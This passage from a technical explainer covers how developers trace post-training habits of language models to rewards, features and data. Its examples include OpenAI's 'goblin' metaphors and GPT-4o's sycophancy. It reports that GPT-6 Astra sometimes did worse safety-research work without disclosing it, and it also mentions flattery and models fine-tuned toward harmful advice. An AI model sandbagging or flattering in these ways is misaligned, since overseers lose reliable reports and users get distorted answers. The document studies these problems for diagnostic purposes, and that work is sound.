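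The autoencoder in this test belonged to a separate model that processed the replies, and neither method used Gemini's internal activations. The result shows that a dictionary of features adds little when applied only to text, but not that comparing outputs is as good as comparing activations.

Both methods of comparing outputs failed to detect that one test model had learned to assume the user was a woman, because the assumption almost never showed in replies to the chosen prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed it. When a habit does show in replies, comparing outputs is the sensible first step. It doesn't require access to the model's parameters, and its first stage takes about 1,000 queries, compared with the 500,000 that Jiralerspong and Bricken used.

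### From a feature to a reply, and back to the comparisons

Steering shows that a feature can cause a behaviour, but not that it caused a particular reply. To test that, a developer can subtract the feature while the policy processes the reply and measure how the reply's probability changes. In the two-reply example, preference training raised B from 40% to 64.4%. If subtracting a feature lowered B to 52%, that feature would account for about half of the rise. The caution about hybrids in patching also applies here.

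Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence than finding one. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept many false alarms in return for fewer misses, arguing that steering can filter out the false alarms. This is a reasonable defence of crosscoders as a screening tool. But if a developer's crosscoder finds no feature for flattery, training may still have changed the model's flattery. The change may be in another layer, in a shared feature, or in the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

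A feature, like a SHAP value, contains no record of the data that produced it. This is the most serious objection to using features for attribution, and Jiralerspong and Bricken accordingly make no claim about where their features came from. Researchers can use a feature as a target for another method, for instance as a probe for ranking the comparisons. That makes the search more precise, but confirming a cause still requires retraining.

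Even with a perfect feature for giving in to pushback, the developer could not trace the habit to a few comparisons in Olmo 3's data, because the cause seems to be spread across many of them. The developer could instead try to suppress the habit by subtracting the feature whenever the model runs, without learning which comparisons taught it. In the tests by Kassem and colleagues, this only partly worked. Subtracting a feature from the fine-tuned models reduced harmful advice less than adding the feature to the original models increased it.

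## Explaining a habit by the rewards it earned

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning produces a reward for every reply the policy writes during training. A developer who keeps these replies and their rewards can investigate a habit by comparing the rewards of replies that show it with those of replies that don't. If the replies with the habit earned more, training probably strengthened it. This comparison gives a macro-level explanation and needs no gradients or activations.

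Storing the replies is inexpensive even for a very large model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. At 2,000 tokens each, their text would fill about 0.8 terabytes. Agent rollouts can be much longer, but even at 20,000 tokens each, the text would fit on a single 20-terabyte drive.

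Sorting the rollouts is almost free if the habit is using a particular word, because a text search can find it. Sorting them for a habit like flattery requires a language model as a judge. Judging all 100 million rollouts would cost about $66,000 at the price per reply that Xiao and Aranguri paid for OLMo 2, though a sample of a few thousand would often be enough.

### Why the replies must answer the same task

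Comparing rewards across different tasks can give the wrong answer, for example when a habit is common in casual chat, where rewards are high, and rare in coding, where they are low.

| Task | Replies with the habit | Average reward | Replies without it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 80 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Coding | 10 | 0.2 | 90 | 0.3 |
| Both | 90 | 0.73 | 110 | 0.41 |

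Across all replies, the habit seems to earn 0.32 more reward, but within each task it earns 0.1 less. GRPO compares each reply only with others to the same prompt, so it would make the habit rarer.

When the reward is a sum of several scores, the developer can also find out which score favours the habit. Suppose the reward is a correctness score plus a style score. Replies with the habit get 0.02 less for correctness and 0.20 more for style than other replies to the same task. Their total reward is then 0.18 higher because of the style score. The two scores contribute to GRPO's advantages in the same proportions.

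This requires storing each score separately, since the total does not show which score was responsible. It also works less well when the scores are not simply added together, as with Microsoft AI's safety override.

### The selection equation

A difference in reward shows whether training should strengthen a habit, but not how quickly. For this, Reflection borrowed an idea from population genetics, where the spread of a trait depends on how common it already is and how much it helps its carriers. Its equation for GRPO is

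push on the trait per batch = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of rollouts that show the trait, and Ā is their average advantage, measured in standard deviations of the rewards within a group. The constant κη describes how fast a model learns under a particular training recipe.

Suppose 10% of rollouts show a trait. They earn 1.3 on average and the others earn 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group. The gap between them, which Reflection calls g, is then 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 standard deviations. Advantages average zero over a group, so rollouts with the trait have an average advantage of +0.45 and the others −0.05. If κη is 0.1, the pushes are

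with the trait: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = +0.0045

without the trait: 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.0045

The log-odds of the trait rise by the difference, 0.009, which takes its share from 10% to 10.08%. The same steps with symbols in place of numbers give the general form:

change in log-odds per batch ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

Apart from the constant, this is the same update as in the earlier example, where a small change altered later rollouts. The product π(1 − π) is largest when half the rollouts show the trait and close to zero when almost all or almost none do. If we keep κη at 0.1 and hold g fixed, the equation gives these results after 1,000 batches.

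| Share at the start | g | Share after 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.5 | 0.11% |
| 1% | +0.5 | 16% |
| 10% | +0.5 | 98.7% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | −0.5 | 0.95% |

The first three traits have the same reward advantage, yet one hardly spreads and another becomes almost universal. To predict the effect of training, a developer therefore needs to know how often each trait appeared beforehand, as well as how much reward it earned.

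Reflection ran into this problem when training Beam to decline questions it could not answer. Beam rarely declined at first, so reinforcement learning had little to reward. Reflection therefore began with demonstrations, of which 66% declined to answer and 33% answered correctly. It then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer.

These rewards also show how an average over tasks can hide what training does. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, answering earns 0.3 on average, so declining earns 0.2 more. If it gets a question right 70% of the time, declining earns 0.2 less. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the two differences average to zero, even though training makes declining more common on the hard questions and less common on the easy ones.

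### Predictions for 318 training runs

To use the equation, Reflection measures π and g from a few dozen groups of scored replies before reinforcement learning begins. It estimates κη from one completed run and reuses that estimate for other runs.

Its largest test predicted how much rewards would rise rather than how common a trait would become. The version for rewards is

change in average reward per batch = κη × (standard deviation of rewards within a group)

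Rewards rise quickly while the policy's replies to a prompt differ in quality and stop rising once the replies all score the same. Across 318 training runs, the equation's predicted gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Reflection compared this with a simpler prediction based on the pass@k ceiling, which is roughly how well the model does when only the best of k attempts counts. That prediction had a correlation of 0.46. The equation explains about 62% of the variation and the simpler prediction about 21%.

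This result supports the equation for traits only indirectly, because the two formulas can disagree. In the earlier group of five As with a reward of 1 and three Bs with a reward of 2, if B is the trait and κη is 0.1, the trait equation predicts that the average reward will rise by 0.023, while the reward equation predicts 0.048. The gap widens for rarer traits, for which the trait equation predicts very slow growth. The 318 runs do not test that prediction.

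Reflection tested the trait equation on misbehaviours that a grader could detect. Using the same κη and only measurements taken before training, it predicted whether each misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. It then used such predictions to choose filters and reward changes that would discourage replies built from templates and unnecessary formatting. Unlike most of the methods discussed so far, this lets a developer find a badly chosen reward before paying for the training run.

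The forecasts also help reconcile two views of post-training. Other developers have reported that most behaviours relevant to safety are already present after supervised fine-tuning, much as Yang and colleagues found for sycophancy. Reflection agrees that the supervised checkpoint is informative but found that reinforcement learning can greatly change how often behaviours occur. Under the equation, a behaviour keeps its earlier frequency if the rewards neither favour nor penalise it.

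Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) treats the same problem more formally by introducing Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They argue that measurements would give researchers a common basis for testing claims, now mostly qualitative, about why traits spread. They also want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can remove those pressures instead of suppressing the traits.

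### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented investigation of this kind at a leading laboratory. The company's models had developed a harmless habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No test score fell and no training measurement jumped, so nothing pointed to a particular change as the cause.

The first clear sign of the habit came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

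The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with instructions to be playful and to avoid taking serious subjects too seriously. Its replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as elsewhere. If the increase had come from an internet trend, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly.

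The instructions alone could have explained this concentration. But mentions of goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to adopt a personality. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the rollouts with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

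This figure would be fairly weak evidence on its own. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but at least 21 are needed to produce 76.2%, with 16 in favour of creatures. A signal unrelated to creatures would reach 16 or more out of 21 by chance about 1.3% of the time. In an audit of 20 such signals, at least one would do so about 23% of the time, assuming that the signals and datasets are independent. However, the user data had already pointed to the Nerdy personality, so it would be a considerable coincidence if the signal for that personality stood out by chance.

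The Nerdy reward applied only to rollouts with the Nerdy instructions, which left unexplained the third of goblin mentions that appeared without them. OpenAI therefore tracked the two words through training, with and without those instructions. As the words became more common in Nerdy replies, they became more common in other replies by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy replies to the others.

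The equal proportions are consistent with training having raised the word's log-odds by the same amount in both settings. For a rare word, a given rise in log-odds multiplies the probability by nearly the same factor, whatever the starting probability. A rise that takes "goblin" from 1% to 3% of Nerdy replies would take it from 0.01% to 0.03% of other replies. The second change is tiny, but ChatGPT writes far more replies without the Nerdy personality than with it. Another reward that favoured goblins everywhere could have produced the same pattern, though the audit found no other signal that stood out in this way.

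The selection equation suggests why a personality that few people used could have had such a large effect. A reward can act only on words that the policy already writes. If the Nerdy instructions also made goblins 78 times as common during training, the same reward advantage would have raised the word's log-odds about 78 times as fast. Training with those instructions may therefore have strengthened a word that was too rare in other replies for a reward to affect.

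### Goblins in the next model

Later training could spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. If the rewarded rollouts mention goblins more often, so do the demonstrations, and the next model starts with a higher share of goblin mentions. In the earlier table, a trait that started at 1% ended at 16%, while one that started at 10% ended at 98.7%.

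When OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. So the original word search had missed part of the habit, and a reward comparison limited to those two words would have missed it too.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in replies from GPT-5.4's reasoning version. If the personality's former users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%. The observed decline confirms that the Nerdy instructions brought out goblins in a model that had already finished training, but it doesn't test whether the Nerdy reward had taught the model to use them.

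OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress it, and published a command for users who wanted to restore the habit.

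The account gives no goblin rate for a model trained entirely after these changes. That rate would be useful to know because filtering failed to remove the habits learned from Gemini's replies.

### The cost in time and records

About four months passed between the first measurement and the end of the Nerdy personality, mostly because the early signal was small and gave OpenAI little reason to investigate until the habit became obvious. Computation was probably not the main reason for the delay, since counting words and comparing stored rewards takes very little of it.

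Taking a few months to find the cause of a habit creates extra work when a company trains new models on the output of old ones. By the time OpenAI knew what had happened, it had to deal with the original reward, the demonstrations that contained its effects and another model that had already learned from them.

The investigation also depended on records that a company has to decide to keep:

- replies to users, labelled with the personality they had chosen
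- rollouts from reinforcement learning, with a separate score from each reward signal
- replies from several points in training, with and without the Nerdy instructions
- the supervised data for the next model

An outsider could have counted goblins in ChatGPT's replies but could not have made any of the comparisons that identified the reward.

The most direct test would have been to retrain a model without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI does not report doing so. Retraining a large model is expensive. Reflection's reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours if all of them ran throughout. Even at the $2.50 an hour used earlier for the older H100, repeating it would cost more than $17 million. A shorter run from a late checkpoint would cost much less and might be enough to show whether goblins still became more common.

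The audit also traced the habit only as far as the reward signal. OpenAI does not say whether that signal came from a model trained on people's comparisons or from a judge following written instructions. Finding the comparisons that made the signal favour creatures would require another search, and there would be none to find if the signal came from a judge.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

Human feedback had a more direct role in an earlier case. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company listed several changes that might have contributed. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which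 had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores flattering replies 0.2 lower than other replies to the same prompt. With that signal alone, flattery becomes rarer. If the developer then adds user ratings, which score flattering replies 0.3 higher, and gives each signal half the weight, flattery has a net advantage of 0.05 and becomes more common. The main signal still penalises flattery as much as before, so an audit of that signal alone would find nothing wrong. The developer has to compare the total reward as well as its parts.

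OpenAI published no such figures for GPT-4o. Its explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the goblin case, where the company compared the rewards of actual rollouts. OpenAI also attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, so it may not have had a single cause.

GPT-4o's flattery began with a single update, so OpenAI could fix it by restoring the previous version, without knowing exactly which change had caused it. But the goblin references had built up over several models, and going back would have meant giving up months of other improvements.

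A laboratory may not always find the cause of a habit. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. The company said the problem had grown during reinforcement learning, but the exact cause remained unknown.

### Traits that nobody has named

Someone has to choose a trait before comparing rewards. The goblin investigation began with a request from one researcher who had happened to notice the word "goblin". Without that request, user complaints about overfamiliarity might have led to a search for different words.

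Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use a language model to propose the traits. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs checkpoints saved during training and a reward that it can compute for any reply. It builds a short list of objectives, such as conciseness, whose weighted combination should reproduce the reward. It works as follows:

1. Find prompts on which the current list predicts the reward poorly.
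2. Show a language model the replies that successive checkpoints gave to those prompts, and ask it to describe the main trend.
3. Keep the description that most improves the predictions.
4. Check with several language-model judges that they can apply the description consistently with the method's own scores, and check that the trait changes over training in a regular way, for instance by rising steadily or levelling off.
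5. Repeat until the list reaches a length chosen in advance.

Chen and colleagues report that the lists captured more than 90% of reward behaviour, both when they knew the true objectives and when they used popular open-source reward models. In a case study on safety, Obj-Disco consistently detected that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, while rival methods rarely did. A developer might not have thought to test for this, because the reward model was supposed to make the policy safer.

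A list that explains most of the reward can still omit a rare habit. A word that appears in 0.1% of replies and raises the reward by half a standard deviation accounts for only about 0.025% of the variation in rewards. Adding it to the list would barely improve Obj-Disco's explanation, and the method is designed to find systematic trends rather than isolated exceptions. The word could still become common later if the model's rollouts were reused as demonstrations, so a company would still need reports from users and employees, as OpenAI did.

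The method also doesn't work if the developer kept only the final model, because it compares checkpoints to find changes. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a model the size of Beam takes up 1 terabyte. Storing ten of them is affordable, but the developer has to save them before knowing what questions will come up.

### Traits that occur together

Even with the right trait, a difference in reward does not prove that the trait caused it. Suppose a reward favours playful replies and does not depend on whether they mention goblins. Of eight rollouts, four are playful and earn 2, and the other four earn 1. Two of the playful replies mention goblins. These two average 2 and the remaining six average 1.33, so mentioning goblins appears to add 0.67, even though playful replies earn 2 with or without goblins.

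Training would still tend to make goblins more common in this example, because it raises the probability of whole replies and the goblins all appear in well-rewarded ones. So a developer can use the comparison to predict correctly that the habit will grow, but still be wrong about why, which matters when trying to fix it. If playful replies earn higher rewards, a model penalised for the word "goblin" may start mentioning raccoons and pigeons instead.

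Comparing only equally playful replies would control for playfulness, but a goblin reply may also be longer, more informal or more imaginative. A better test is to replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave everything else alone and score both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward favours the word itself. This takes one more run of the reward model per reply, far less compute than retraining the policy. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures, but it does not report a test like this, so the reward may have favoured a playful style in which creatures were common.

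Editing is harder for a habit such as sycophancy. Removing the flattery from a reply can change its tone, length and sometimes its answer, any of which could explain why one version scores higher. Editors may also disagree about what a version without flattery should say.

### A single goblin

Suppose a model calls a user's software bug a "little goblin". The audit shows that OpenAI's training rewarded such language, but it cannot show that the reward caused this particular use. The model also learned from text in which people wrote about goblins, so it might have used the word without the reward.

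The word frequencies give a rough idea of the uncertainty. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" was 2.75 times its earlier level. If the new model added goblins but removed none, about 36% of them would have appeared with the previous model too. Under the same assumption, the figure for "gremlin", which rose by 52%, is about 66%. These percentages compare two models that differ in many ways, so they do not isolate the effect of the Nerdy reward.

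A micro-level explanation would need a second model trained without that reward, which the stored rewards cannot supply, however many rollouts the developer kept.
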